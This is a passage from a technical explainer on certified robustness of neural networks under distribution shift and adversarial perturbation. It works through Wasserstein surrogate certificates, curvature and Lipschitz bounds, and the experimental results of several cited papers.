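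The transport cost determines how much the adversary can concentrate its budget. Suppose the cost is the $p$-th power of the distance, and the radius is just large enough to move every input by $\delta$. A share $s$ of the inputs can then move by $\delta s^{-1/p}$ if the rest stay fixed. For example, 1% of the inputs can move by $10\delta$ with the squared distance and by about $3.2\delta$ with the fourth power. As $p$ grows without limit, this distance approaches $\delta$, which is the hard budget.

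A higher power would therefore give a certificate closer to a per-input one, but it would undermine the computation. The fourth power of the distance, for example, has no curvature at the starting point, so no penalty, however large, can cancel upward curvature in the loss there.

### Hard-budget attacks lie inside the ball

The certificate also covers a hard budget, as the chain of inequalities for the test set showed. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) makes the same argument for the population. Moving every input to the worst point within distance $\epsilon$ produces a distribution inside a ball around $P_0$, here of radius $\epsilon^2/2$. A bound for the whole ball therefore holds against every hard-budget attack of size $\epsilon$, including attacks not yet devised. Staib and Jegelka had earlier connected the two problems in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as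 a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, and Bai and colleagues credit them with observing that the distributional adversary is strictly stronger than the hard-budget one.

The extra strength can make the bound loose for someone who cares only about hard budgets. Suppose the loss is again $z^2/2$, but half the data is at 0 and a quarter is at each of $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$. The mean square is still 1, so the worst average loss within radius 0.125 is still 1.125. The adversary reaches it by leaving the points at 0 alone and moving the others outwards by 0.71. A hard budget of the same size lets every point move by 0.5, which gives the points at 0 a loss of 0.125 and the others a loss of 1.83, for an average of 0.98. The certificate is about 15% too high for this attack. If all the data is at $1$ and $-1$ instead, the loss is equally steep at every point, so the adversary gains nothing by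 moving some points further than others, and the certificate equals the worst average loss under the hard budget.

### From average loss to error rate

The certificate bounds the loss, whereas most users want to know how often the network is wrong. With cross-entropy, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label. If the network errs, some other label has a probability at least as high, so $p$ is at most one half and the loss is at least $\log 2$, about 0.693. A share $e$ of errors therefore contributes at least $e \log 2$ to the average loss, and so

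$$e \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\log 2}.$$

If the certified worst-case average loss is 0.05, Markov's inequality with threshold $\log 2$ implies that the network misclassifies at most 7.2% of inputs under any distribution within the radius.

The conversion is crude because it is exact only when every error has a loss of $\log 2$ and every correct prediction has a loss of zero. Networks are often wrong with much more confidence. If each error gave the correct label a probability of 1%, its loss would be 4.6, and an average of 0.05 would allow an error rate of at most 1.1%. Correct predictions also add to the average. With ten classes, a correct prediction can have a loss of about 2.3, because the correct label may have a probability just above 10%. Once the certified average exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the inequality allows an error rate of 100%.

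Maximising average cross-entropy also differs from maximising errors, because the adversary can raise the average by pushing already misclassified images even further from the correct answer, which adds no errors. Bai and colleagues' distributional attack with a per-pixel budget of 8/255 left an average accuracy of 61.3% when it maximised cross-entropy. When they switched to a loss that is constant on misclassified images, so that the attack stopped using its budget on them, accuracy fell to the 45.5% given above.

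They also proposed a sharper conversion, which replaces the threshold $\log 2$ with the network's average loss on its errors. Suppose that clean accuracy is 90%, with an average loss of 0.1 on correctly classified images and 2 on the others, so that the overall average is 0.29. If an attack raises the overall average to 0.48 without changing the average loss in either group, accuracy must have fallen to 80%, since $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.48$. Markov's inequality with the threshold $\log 2$ would only show that the error rate is at most 69%.

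The calculation takes less than two seconds for 100 images, compared with about 3 to 40 minutes for AutoAttack. But it is an approximation for small budgets, and the theorem behind it assumes that small attacks rarely succeed. At a per-pixel budget of 8/255, the calculated lower limit on accuracy was higher than some networks' actual accuracy under AutoAttack, so it was wrong for those networks. Markov's inequality gives a much looser bound, but it always holds. Le and colleagues avoid the conversion by studying the worst-case error rate directly.

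### What the surrogate implies for one labelled input

The duality proof averaged an inequality that already holds at every single point $z$:

$$\ell(z) \le \phi_\gamma(z_0) + \gamma\, c(z, z_0).$$

Suppose that $\phi_\gamma(z_0) = 0.20$ and $\gamma = 2$. At distance $d$ from $z_0$ the transport cost is $d^2/2$, so the loss is at most $0.20 + d^2$. This stays below $\log 2$, and the prediction therefore stays correct, as long as $d$ is less than 0.70. In general, the input is safe within the distance

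$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\log 2 - \phi_\gamma(z_0))}{\gamma}},$$

provided that the surrogate is below $\log 2$. This is a per-input certificate, and the computation of the distributional one has already supplied the number it needs.

It has two conditions. The first is that the true label is known, because the surrogate measures the loss relative to that label. For an unlabelled input, one can use the network's own prediction instead. The same formula then proves that the prediction does not change within distance $r$, though the prediction itself may be wrong.

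The second condition is that the value used for the inner maximum is not below the true maximum. If gradient ascent stopped at a local maximum and returned 0.10 in the example above, the formula would give 0.77, which would not be justified by the true surrogate. The 2% of MNIST training images without a strongly concave inner problem may have little effect on an average, but the individual guarantee does not hold for any of those images. Checking second derivatives only at the data points is not enough, since the curvature may be larger between the starting point and the boundary.

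The distance also depends on the penalty, and the best penalty differs between inputs. For example, a two-class linear classifier might have an input at distance 2 from the decision boundary, with loss $\log(1 + e^{-(2-d)})$ after the input moves $d$ towards the boundary. The smoothness constant is 0.25.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Surrogate | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.145 | 1.48 |
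| 0.25 | 0.193 | 2.00 |

At $\gamma = 0.25$, the adversary's best move ends exactly on the boundary and the certificate is exact. For an input at distance 1, the certificate is exact at a penalty of 0.5. For an input at distance 4, the lowest penalty that smoothness allows, 0.25, certifies a distance of only 2.32. The classifier is linear, so all the curvature in this example comes from the cross-entropy. Working with the classifier's scores instead of the loss can give a better certificate.

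### Certificates from bounds on curvature

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, certified single inputs in this way. They start with $f(x)$, the network's score for the true label minus its score for some wrong label, both taken before the network converts scores into probabilities. The wrong label overtakes the true one where $f$ falls to zero, so they seek a lower bound on the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest such point, $x^\star$.

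For any number $\eta$,

$$\tfrac12\|x^\star - x_0\|^2 \;\ge\; \min_x \Big\{ \tfrac12\|x - x_0\|^2 + \eta f(x) \Big\}.$$

This holds because $f(x^\star) = 0$, so the expression in braces equals the left side at $x^\star$, and its minimum cannot be higher. With $\eta = 1/\gamma$, this is the surrogate's single-input bound, with $-f$ as the loss and a threshold of zero instead of $\log 2$. The inner problem is also easy under the same condition as before. If $f$ never curves downward by more than $K$, the problem is convex whenever $0 < \eta \le 1/K$, or equivalently when the penalty $\gamma$ is at least $K$.

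Singla and Feizi tune the penalty $\eta$ separately for each input. Their algorithm tries up to 30 values of $\eta$, each with up to 20 descent steps. It raises $\eta$ while the end point is still on the correct side of the boundary and lowers it otherwise. If the end point lands on the boundary, the lower bound is exact, and that point is provably the closest to the input where the chosen wrong label scores as high as the correct one.

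The method needs a proved value for $K$. For a network with one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives depends on the input only through the second derivatives of the activation function, which lie in a known range. Setting each to its most extreme value gives matrices that bound the curvature everywhere. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi derived a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term is the largest second derivative of the activation function, times the square of a bound on how fast the layer responds to the input, times a bound on how strongly the layer affects the final score. The bounds on the response are products of the norms of the weight matrices. These products are known to be loose, and squaring them increases the error, so if the product for one layer is 8 times too large, its square is 64 times too large.

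Since the sum depends only on the weights, training can reduce it directly. Curvature-based Robust Training adds a multiple of $K$ to the cross-entropy and trains on perturbed images. To perturb an image, it minimises $f$ plus a penalty on the squared distance, and adjusts the penalty until the move has a chosen length. If the move reaches exactly that length, no other move of the same length or less lowers $f$ further. The method uses a transport penalty to solve a hard-budget problem, but it must search for the penalty separately for each image.

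On MNIST, this exact solution was rare without curvature control. At a length of 0.5, the search provably found the worst perturbation for 5% of inputs with a two-layer sigmoid network, and for none with three or four layers. After training with the curvature term, it did so for all inputs in all three networks. It also provably found the closest boundary point for 44%, 23% and 20% of inputs, up from 2% or less. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points for the two-layer network and by 3 points for the four-layer one.

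The main comparison was at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, roughly a sixth of the average Euclidean norm of an MNIST image. The last column gives the best result from two other methods, which bound the network's activations layer by layer. One of them is a later version of Wong and Kolter's method.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best rival's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
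| 2 | 98.7% | 69.8% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 57.8% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 95.6% | 53.2% | 44.7% |

The advantage shrinks with depth, as expected from a bound built from products of norms. These figures are also not full per-input certificates because, unless they stated otherwise, Singla and Feizi considered only the label with the second-highest score as the wrong label. A label that starts in third place can have a nearer boundary if its score rises faster, so proving robustness requires the smallest distance over all wrong labels. Singla and Feizi used small, fully connected networks and left CIFAR-10 out of the main comparison because such networks perform poorly on it.

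Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, removed several of these restrictions. They bound how fast the gradient can change, and build the bound up layer by layer from bounds on the layers before. This works for convolutional networks. It also covers ELUs, the units in the 2017 experiments, which have no second derivative at zero. For each wrong label, let $m$ be the lead of the correct label's score, $g$ the length of the gradient of that lead at the input, and $K$ the bound on its curvature. A move of length $r$ can reduce the lead by at most $gr + Kr^2/2$, so the prediction is safe up to

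$$r = \frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2Km}}{K},$$

and the certificate is the smallest such $r$ over all the wrong labels. No search is necessary.

A simpler certificate divides the lead by the steepest slope of the score difference anywhere. With a lead of 2 and a steepest slope of 2, it proves a distance of 1. If the slope at the input is only 1, the curvature formula gives 1.24 for $K = 1$, but 0.78 for $K = 4$. The curvature formula improves on the simpler certificate only if the curvature is low, here below 2, so training has to keep it low.

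On CIFAR-10, a six-layer fully connected network trained with this curvature bound reached 62.1% clean accuracy. Entesari and colleagues certified 52.1% of the test images at a distance of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 29.2% at three times that distance. An earlier method based on slopes alone certified 42.7% and 12.6% on a network of the same design. In a separate experiment on another six-layer network, they certified 47.2% of images at the shorter distance, and the network classified 48.5% correctly under a projected gradient descent attack. The certified share was therefore within 1.3 points of the highest possible for that network. These distances are small, and the clean accuracy is far below that of ordinary image classifiers.

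### Which part of the average is unavoidable

The distributional certificate averages the surrogates, but anyone who computes it on a labelled sample has one surrogate per example and can instead turn each into a distance within which that example is safe. Suppose two networks each have an average surrogate of 0.20 on 100 test inputs at $\gamma = 2$. In the first, every surrogate is 0.20, so every input is safe within 0.70. In the second, 95 surrogates are 0.05 and five are 3.05, so 95 inputs are safe within 0.80 and the other five have no guarantee. Both networks have the same distributional certificate at this penalty, although the second may already misclassify five of the inputs without any attack.

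Even without the individual values, the average limits how many inputs can be unprotected. The surrogates are never negative and average 0.20, so at most 40% of them can be 0.5 or more. The remaining inputs, at least 60%, are safe within 0.44. Applying Markov's inequality to the distributional certificate at the matching radius gives a weaker bound, an error rate of at most 57%, because that calculation also allows for uneven attacks. The individual surrogates identify which inputs are safe, which neither figure does. One can also combine per-input distances into a bound for a whole Wasserstein ball.

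The certificate's restriction to a population average is partly unavoidable. An adversary limited only in its average transport cost can always move one input a long way, so a guarantee for that input requires a separate limit on how far it moves.

The other unavoidable part concerns inputs that arrive after testing, without labels. A per-input certificate can prove that the prediction for such an input is stable, but not that it is correct. Labelled test data can support a claim about frequency, such as what fraction of future inputs from the same source the network will classify correctly despite small changes. The certified accuracies of Singla and Feizi and of Entesari and colleagues are population-level figures of this kind, although each certificate behind them concerns a single image.

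## Why does the guarantee hold only for small radii?

The certificate is a valid upper bound at every radius, but it is tight only at the achieved radius. A tight certificate for large shifts therefore requires an adversary that moves the examples far, which requires a low penalty $\gamma$. But gradient ascent is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation only when $\gamma$ is above the smoothness constant $L$. For deep networks, the provable upper bound on $L$ is usually very high, and the true value of $L$ is unknown.

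### How far an example can move

The adversary moves each example by the length of the loss gradient at its destination, divided by $\gamma$. If that gradient is never longer than $G$, and $\gamma$ is at least $L$, then

$$\|z^\star - z_0\| = \frac{\|\nabla \ell(z^\star)\|}{\gamma} \le \frac{G}{L}.$$

Call $G/L$ the reach. The achieved radius is an average of half the squared distances, so it can't exceed $G^2/(2L^2)$.

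A simple case is a classifier with a single input $x$ and the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-wx})$, which is the cross-entropy for two classes. Its decision boundary is at $x = 0$, and a larger weight $w$ makes it more confident on either side. The slope of the loss never exceeds $w$, and its second derivative peaks at $w^2/4$ on the boundary. So $G = w$, $L = w^2/4$ and the reach is at most $4/w$. With $w = 10$, no example can move farther than 0.4, and the achieved radius is at most 0.08. Doubling $w$ halves the reach without moving the boundary.

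Most examples move much less than this, because the slope is close to $w$ only for inputs that the classifier gets badly wrong. At the threshold penalty, $\gamma = 25$, an example at 0.2 moves exactly to the boundary, but an example at 0.5 moves by only 0.003. If all the data sit at 0.5, the achieved radius is about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, and the certificate is loose at any radius of practical interest. At radius 0.05, the certificate gives $25 \times 0.05 + 0.007 = 1.257$, while the true worst-case average loss is 0.507. The adversary reaches that loss by moving about a tenth of the examples a distance of about 1.

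The quadratic loss $z^2/2$ has no such limit, because its slope keeps growing with distance. No finite $G$ bounds the slope, and every radius has a matching penalty above the threshold, as in the earlier worked example. The restriction to small radii therefore comes from losses that combine a bounded slope with high curvature. A network with smooth units, bounded weights and cross-entropy loss has a bounded slope, like the logistic example.

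### What goes wrong below the threshold

In the logistic example, a penalty of 10 would make the certificate exact at radius 0.05. Duality holds for any penalty, so the only obstacle is computing the surrogate.

Suppose someone lowers the penalty to 8. The inner objective now has two peaks. One is 0.009 from the example and has a height of 0.007. The other is on the far side of the boundary, 1.25 from the example, and its height is also about 1.25. Gradient ascent starts at the example and stops at the nearer, lower peak. The reported certificate at radius 0.05 is then

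$$8 \times 0.05 + 0.007 = 0.407,$$

which is less than the true worst-case loss of 0.507. The number is not an upper bound at all. With the correct surrogate the certificate would be 1.65, which is valid but loose.

Errors of this kind always make the certificate too low, since no point that a search returns can score above the maximum. They are also hard to notice, because the gradient is zero at the false peak as well as the true one, so the usual stopping test succeeds. The correction for stopping gradient ascent early doesn't help, because it divides by $\gamma - L$ and is valid only above the threshold. A plot would show both peaks if the input were a single number, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, which is too many to search exhaustively.

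Training can continue below the threshold, but the proof no longer applies. The moved examples raise the loss even if they are not the worst ones, and the network may well become more robust, as networks do under hard-budget training. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method then "becomes another heuristic for protection against attacks with large adversarial budgets". They list the restriction to small radii among the limits of their convergence theorem, and say that how to efficiently train systems that are certifiably secure against large perturbations is an open question.

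They also doubt that the usual per-pixel defences help much against large perturbations. An attack that can change every pixel by a large amount can make an image unrecognisable to people, and then the network's answer hardly matters. An attack limited by the sum of all its pixel changes can instead concentrate them on a critical part of the image.

### What the checks on MNIST prove

Verifying that $\gamma$ is above the threshold requires a bound on the curvature of the loss at every input the adversary might reach. The approximate check that Sinha and colleagues suggest computes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, only at the training examples. With their MNIST penalty, set at 0.04 times the average length of an image, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. With half that penalty, it was not strongly concave for over 10% of the data. They describe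 no other check, so both figures presumably come from Hessians at the training examples.

One failed check proves that the inner problem is not concave over the whole input space for any example with the same label. The squared-distance penalty has the same curvature everywhere, so if the loss for the label 7 curves upward too sharply at one image, $\gamma$ is below $L$ for that label. The check failed on 2% of the images, so the assumption behind the convergence theorem was false for this network, at least for some labels.

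The other images can still satisfy a weaker condition that is enough for the computation, which is concavity inside the ball of radius $G/\gamma$ around the example. The worst perturbation lies in that ball, and gradient ascent with step size $1/\gamma$ never leaves it.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the inner problem has a single peak. In the logistic example, the second derivative at 0.5 is only 0.67, so a penalty of 8 passes easily, yet the inner problem has two peaks. Cross-entropy is nearly flat where a network is confidently right and tends to curve most near the decision boundary. Training pushes most examples into the flat part, so a check at the training examples measures curvature where it is likely to be smallest.

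Measurements on a larger network support this. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) found that the gradients and Hessians of a ResNet-18 were more than ten times as large at test images as at training images. A network that meets the smoothness condition on its training data may therefore fail it on new data, even before the inputs are perturbed.

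If the loss cannot exceed $M$, the 2% of images that failed are easy to handle. No surrogate exceeds $M$ either, so using $M$ for those images raises the average by at most $0.02M$. It is harder to prove concavity around the other 98%, which requires a curvature bound that holds between the data points.

### Curvature bounds for deep networks

Entesari and colleagues build such a bound from a rule for two functions applied in succession, first $g$ and then $f$. Let $S$ stand for a bound on the slope of a function and $C$ for a bound on its curvature. The combined function $h$ satisfies

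$$C_h \le S_f\, C_g + C_f\, S_g^2.$$

In the first term, the slope of $f$ multiplies the curvature of $g$. In the second, the slope of $g$ is squared, because a second derivative measures the response to two successive changes of the input, and $g$ scales each change by its slope.

When the rule is applied layer by layer, the reach one can prove for the network's scores shrinks with depth. If every layer has slope 2 and curvature 1, the curvature bound is 6 for two layers, 28 for three, 120 for four and 2,016 for six, while the slope bound only doubles with each layer. The provable reach is the slope bound divided by the curvature bound, so it falls from 0.67 with two layers to 0.03 with six. If every layer has slope 1, the curvatures add up, so six layers give a curvature bound of 6 and a reach of 0.17. Entesari and colleagues recommend such layers for this reason. The same rule covers the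 cross-entropy, which counts as one more function at the end.

The true curvature also grows with depth, but apparently much more slowly than the bounds. Singla and Feizi compared their own bound with the largest curvature they observed at MNIST test images, averaged over pairs of labels. All the networks below have sigmoid units and trained on perturbed images, half of them with an added penalty on the curvature bound:

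| Layers | Curvature penalty | Largest observed curvature | Proved bound | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 7.2 | 72 | 98.8% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 98.6% |
| 3 | none | 19 | 3,295 | 98.5% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 98.2% |
| 4 | none | 87 | 343,582 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10 | 97.8% |

Without the penalty, the gap between the observed value and the proven bound grows from a factor of 10 with two layers to almost 4,000 with four. The true value lies between them, but there is good evidence that much of the gap comes from the looseness of the bound. On a four-layer network with ordinary training, Singla and Feizi could certify an average distance of 0.0045. CROWN, which bounds the slopes of the units instead, certified 0.195 on the same kind of network, so the network was far more robust than the curvature bound could prove.

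The problem persists in newer architectures. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) derives a curvature bound for part of a pretrained attention model, the type of network behind current language models. The bound is 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. The formula for the normalisation step alone is loose by a factor of only 13 to 16, so most of the excess comes from multiplying norms.

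Considering only inputs near the example can tighten the bounds. Singla and Feizi did this for a two-layer network with ordinary training and raised the average certified distance from 0.50 to 0.58, but a straightforward extension to deeper networks brought no significant gain. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) bounds the Hessian over a chosen region using the slopes that each unit can take there.

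Entesari and colleagues fix one of the two points being compared. Their anchored constant $L_0$ bounds how much the gradient can differ from its value at one chosen example, per unit of distance from that example. They use it to certify single inputs, and on MNIST networks of various depths it was well below the global constant. It also bounds the robust surrogate. The loss can rise above its tangent at $z_0$ by at most $L_0/2$ times the squared distance, so for any $\gamma$ above $L_0$,

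$$\phi_\gamma(z_0) \le \ell(z_0) + \frac{\|\nabla \ell(z_0)\|^2}{2(\gamma - L_0)}.$$

This holds however many peaks the inner problem has, and it requires no search. In the logistic example, $L_0$ at 0.5 is about 12.5, half the global constant. A penalty of 13 then gives a certificate of 0.66 at radius 0.05, which is much closer to the true value of 0.507 than the 1.257 from the global threshold. It is also a valid upper bound, whereas the figure of 0.407 is below the true value.

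A newer approach makes checks at data points more useful. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, bound how fast the Hessian itself can change. If it changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance and the largest upward curvature at an example is $\lambda$, the curvature within distance $r$ is at most $\lambda + Hr$. A check that passes at the example therefore proves that the inner problem is concave within

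$$r = \frac{\gamma - \lambda}{H}.$$

In the logistic example, $H$ is about 96, so the check at 0.5 with $\gamma = 8$ proves concavity only within 0.076. The second peak is 1.25 away, far outside that range.

Depth is again the difficulty, because the layer-by-layer rule for $H$ contains the cube of the earlier layers' slope, whereas the rule for curvature contains its square. Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on a small controller for a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. To bound the states the quadrotor could reach within one second, they split the input region into smaller and smaller boxes until the bounds were tight enough. Compared with Sharifi and Fazlyab's method, the new bound cut the number of branches in this search from about 908,000 to 120,000 at a loose tolerance. At a tighter tolerance it cut them from 1.6 million to 435,000, though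 the running time hardly changed. Even the reduced searches are large for a network with six inputs, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs.

### Does training for low curvature extend the reach?

In the logistic example, lowering $w$ from 10 to 1 makes the classifier less confident but changes none of its predictions. The bound on the reach rises from 0.4 to 4, and the clean loss at 0.5 rises from 0.007 to 0.474. At radius 0.05, the certificate is now exact and equals 0.605, whereas the best certificate that the global threshold allowed with $w = 10$ was 1.257.

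Srinivas and colleagues lowered the measured curvature of a real network with little loss of accuracy. They measured curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient at the same point. The reciprocal of this ratio is a distance, a local counterpart of the reach. To lower the curvature, they used smooth units with a trainable sharpness, limited how much each layer can stretch its input, and penalised long gradients. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the average ratio fell from 271 to 25, which corresponds to a rise in the local reach from about 0.004 to 0.04, while accuracy went from 77.4% to 77.3%. However, these ratios are averages at test images, so they don't guarantee low curvature between those images.

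A longer reach does not by itself make a network robust. With the curvature measures alone, the ratio fell to 70, but accuracy under a gradient attack of Euclidean size 0.2 was only 17.7%, against 16.1% for the ordinary network. The gradients were still as large as before. Penalising them as well raised accuracy under attack to 42.7%, close to the 45.0% from adversarial training. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) reports another penalty that flattens a network's response to its input, with accuracy similar to an established method's on MNIST and a toy data set. That penalty also controls a measured quantity and yields no proved bound.

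Proving the guarantee at larger radii means giving up more accuracy. Singla and Feizi's search for the worst perturbation at distance 0.5 directly tests whether the proof reaches that far, because the search keeps its penalty in the range where the problem is provably convex. On their four-layer MNIST network, the search never succeeded without curvature control, and clean accuracy was 98.2%. A curvature penalty of 0.03 made the search succeed for 44% of inputs and lowered accuracy to 96.3%. Raising the curvature penalty to 0.05 made it succeed for practically all inputs, at 95.8% accuracy.

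On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy from training for low curvature varied widely between architectures. Entesari and colleagues' six-layer fully connected network was about 62% accurate with either low-curvature or standard training. The accuracy of their convolutional network dropped from 80.0% to 61.2%, while the share of images they could certify at a distance of 0.14 rose from zero to 49.5%. A smaller loss than these 19 points may be possible, since their procedure strengthens the curvature penalty whenever training accuracy is above 60%.

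## Do other certificates for shifted distributions reach further?

Computing the 2017 certificate requires a penalty above the smoothness constant, so for a deep network the bound is usually tight only at small radii. Several alternatives replace curvature with simpler properties of the network, such as its steepest slope or the mean and variance of its losses, which lets some of them cover larger radii or much larger models. But most are loose, and one popular estimate isn't an upper bound.

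### Slopes anywhere and slopes at the data

Let $G$ be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input, also called its Lipschitz constant. A transport plan raises the average loss by at most $G$ times the average distance it moves the data. Within radius $\rho$ the mean squared distance is at most $2\rho$, so the average distance is at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$, and

$$V(\rho) \le \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(Z)] + G\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

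This Lipschitz certificate is a true upper bound at every radius. It needs no search and no smooth gradient, so it also covers ReLU networks. Chu attributes it to work in robust optimization and notes that it is tight for linear models.

The first-order estimate behind the 2023 attack of Bai and colleagues uses the slopes at the data points instead of the steepest slope anywhere. For the Euclidean cost, it is

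$$V(\rho) \approx \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(Z)] + \sqrt{2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\|\nabla \ell(Z)\|^2}.$$

Its error vanishes only as the radius shrinks, so it is not an upper bound.

The two formulas can give very different answers. For the logistic classifier with weight 10 and all the data at 0.5, $G$ is 10, but the slope at the data is only 0.067. The 2017 certificate uses the threshold penalty, 25:

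| Radius $\rho$ | First-order estimate | Exact worst-case loss | 2017 certificate | Lipschitz certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 1.26 | 3.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 5.01 | 12.51 | 10.01 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 15.00 | 50.01 | 20.01 |

The first-order estimate is far too low because the loss is almost flat at the data points and steep where the adversary moves them. The estimate can also be too high. For example, if the loss is one minus the probability of the correct label and all the data lie on the decision boundary, the estimate at radius 0.5 is 3, although this loss never exceeds 1.

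The Lipschitz certificate grows with the square root of the radius, while the 2017 certificate grows in proportion to the radius, so the Lipschitz certificate is lower at every radius above 0.32. At radius 0.05, the Lipschitz certificate is six times the true value because its derivation uses only the average distance. An adversary limited to an average distance of 0.316 could move a tiny share of the data extremely far, and the worst-case loss really would be 3.17. Under the squared-distance cost, such long moves would exceed the radius.

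Bai and colleagues tested their estimate of the loss on two WideResNet-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10. One test used hard per-pixel budgets of up to 10/255. The other let the budget vary between images, with a root mean square Euclidean distance of up to 0.625. These networks are far larger than any for which people have computed the 2017 certificate.

### The steepest slope of a deep network

Multiplying the layers' norms gives a quick bound on $G$. It is usually loose, for the same reason that products of norms make curvature bounds loose, although the slope bound contains no squared norms. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks, according to a proof cited in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022).

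Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, nevertheless gave an exact treatment for some ReLU networks. (This is an earlier version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, which concentrates on attacks and on the choice of loss.) In any region where each ReLU unit stays either on or off, the network's scores are a linear function of the input. With two hidden layers, the matrix of that function is

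$$J = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1,$$

where the $W$s are the weight matrices and each $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. A network has finitely many such patterns. For Euclidean distance and cross-entropy, $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest norm of $J$ over all the patterns that occur is a valid Lipschitz constant.

The theorem limits the average distance itself to some $\epsilon$, so the upper bound is the clean loss plus this constant times $\epsilon$. Le and colleagues also construct an attack that gives a lower bound. The adversary moves a share $\epsilon/t$ of the data a distance $t$, so the average distance stays at $\epsilon$ as $t$ grows. The two bounds can coincide if the region with the steepest slope extends forever in the steepest direction.

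The demonstration used a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of eight units and two classes. Eight units have at most 256 on–off patterns, but 1,000 units could have up to $2^{1000}$. Checking only the patterns at the data points is practical, but it gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is not a certificate. The attack can move data without limit, far beyond any possible pixel value, so a bound that is tight when such moves are allowed can still be loose for real images.

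Le and colleagues extended the bounds to networks with smooth units, but the lower bound, as stated, can't hold at every radius because it grows without limit as the radius increases, while a network with bounded scores has bounded cross-entropy. The upper bound is an ordinary Lipschitz certificate and remains valid. For transformers, they derive a constant that grows like $n^{H/2}$, where $n$ is the input size and $H$ the number of layers. With $n = 100$ and 12 layers, this factor alone is $10^{12}$.

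### Concave certificates

A single slope is a crude description of a loss that is steeper in some places than in others. Le and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $|x|$ when $|x| \le 1$ and to $|x|/2 + 1/2$ otherwise. Its steepest slope is 1, but if every data point is at $x = 2$, the worst-case loss rises by only half the average distance the data are allowed to move.

Chu handles such cases with a function in place of the single slope. For an example $z_0$, the rate function is the largest rise in loss that the adversary can achieve at a transport cost of at most $t$:

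$$\Delta(z_0, t) = \sup_{z:\, c(z, z_0) \le t} \big\{\ell(z) - \ell(z_0)\big\}.$$

Gao and Kleywegt's growth rate is a single number that describes only the limiting behaviour as the data move infinitely far away. Chu takes the largest rate function over all the examples and then its least concave majorant $C$, the lowest concave curve on or above it everywhere.

Every move of cost $t$ raises the loss by at most $C(t)$. Since $C$ is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of $C$ over many moves is at most $C$ at their average cost. Hence

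$$V(\rho) \le \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(Z)] + C(\rho),$$

where $P_0$ is the data set. This is a true upper bound, and the loss may be non-smooth, discontinuous or infinitely steep. In the logistic example it equals the exact worst-case loss at all three radii in the table. It is also exact for Le and colleagues' example.

The certificate becomes loose when examples differ in sensitivity, because it applies the sensitivity of the most sensitive example to all of them. With the loss $z^2/2$, data at $1$ and $-1$, and radius 0.125, the certificate is 1.125, which equals the worst-case loss. If half the data is instead at 0 and a quarter at each of $\sqrt2$ and $-\sqrt2$, the worst-case loss is still 1.125, but the certificate rises to 1.33.

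The rate function is harder to compute because at each $t$ it is the worst-case loss under a hard budget, which no practical method computes exactly for a large network. Chu therefore bounds it layer by layer with an "adversarial score", a concave function that limits how far a layer's output can move when its input moves by $t$. For a single tanh unit, which squeezes its input into the range from $-1$ to $1$, the score is $2\tanh(t/2)$. If the input moves by 4, the output moves by at most 1.93, whereas a bound based on the steepest slope, 1, would allow 4. Composing the layers' scores gives a score for the network.

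The improvement depends on units that level off. Chu lists the score of a linear layer, a ReLU unit or the cross-entropy as its steepest slope times $t$, so for a standard ReLU classifier the certificate reduces to the Lipschitz certificate built from products of norms. ELUs don't help either, since their slope is 1 for every positive input.

Chu compared the certificates on a regression task. He took 1,000 random points in Madrid's road network and trained a network with two layers of 16 tanh units to predict the shortest travel time to the city centre from the coordinates. The adversary could alter both the coordinates and the travel times. At budgets up to 0.001, the adversarial score was well below the Lipschitz certificate and less erratic during training than the first-order estimate. All three rose as the training loss fell, so the network became more sensitive.

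Chu's classification experiment measured the gap between training and test accuracy and did not test the certificate. He trained convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images with adversarial examples, and the gap did not grow sharply as the networks got wider or deeper. This fits his theory, in which a bound on a related gap has no separate factor for width or depth, though the bound still contains the product of the layer norms. The largest network for which he evaluated the certificate had 16 units per layer.

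### How much accuracy is left to certify?

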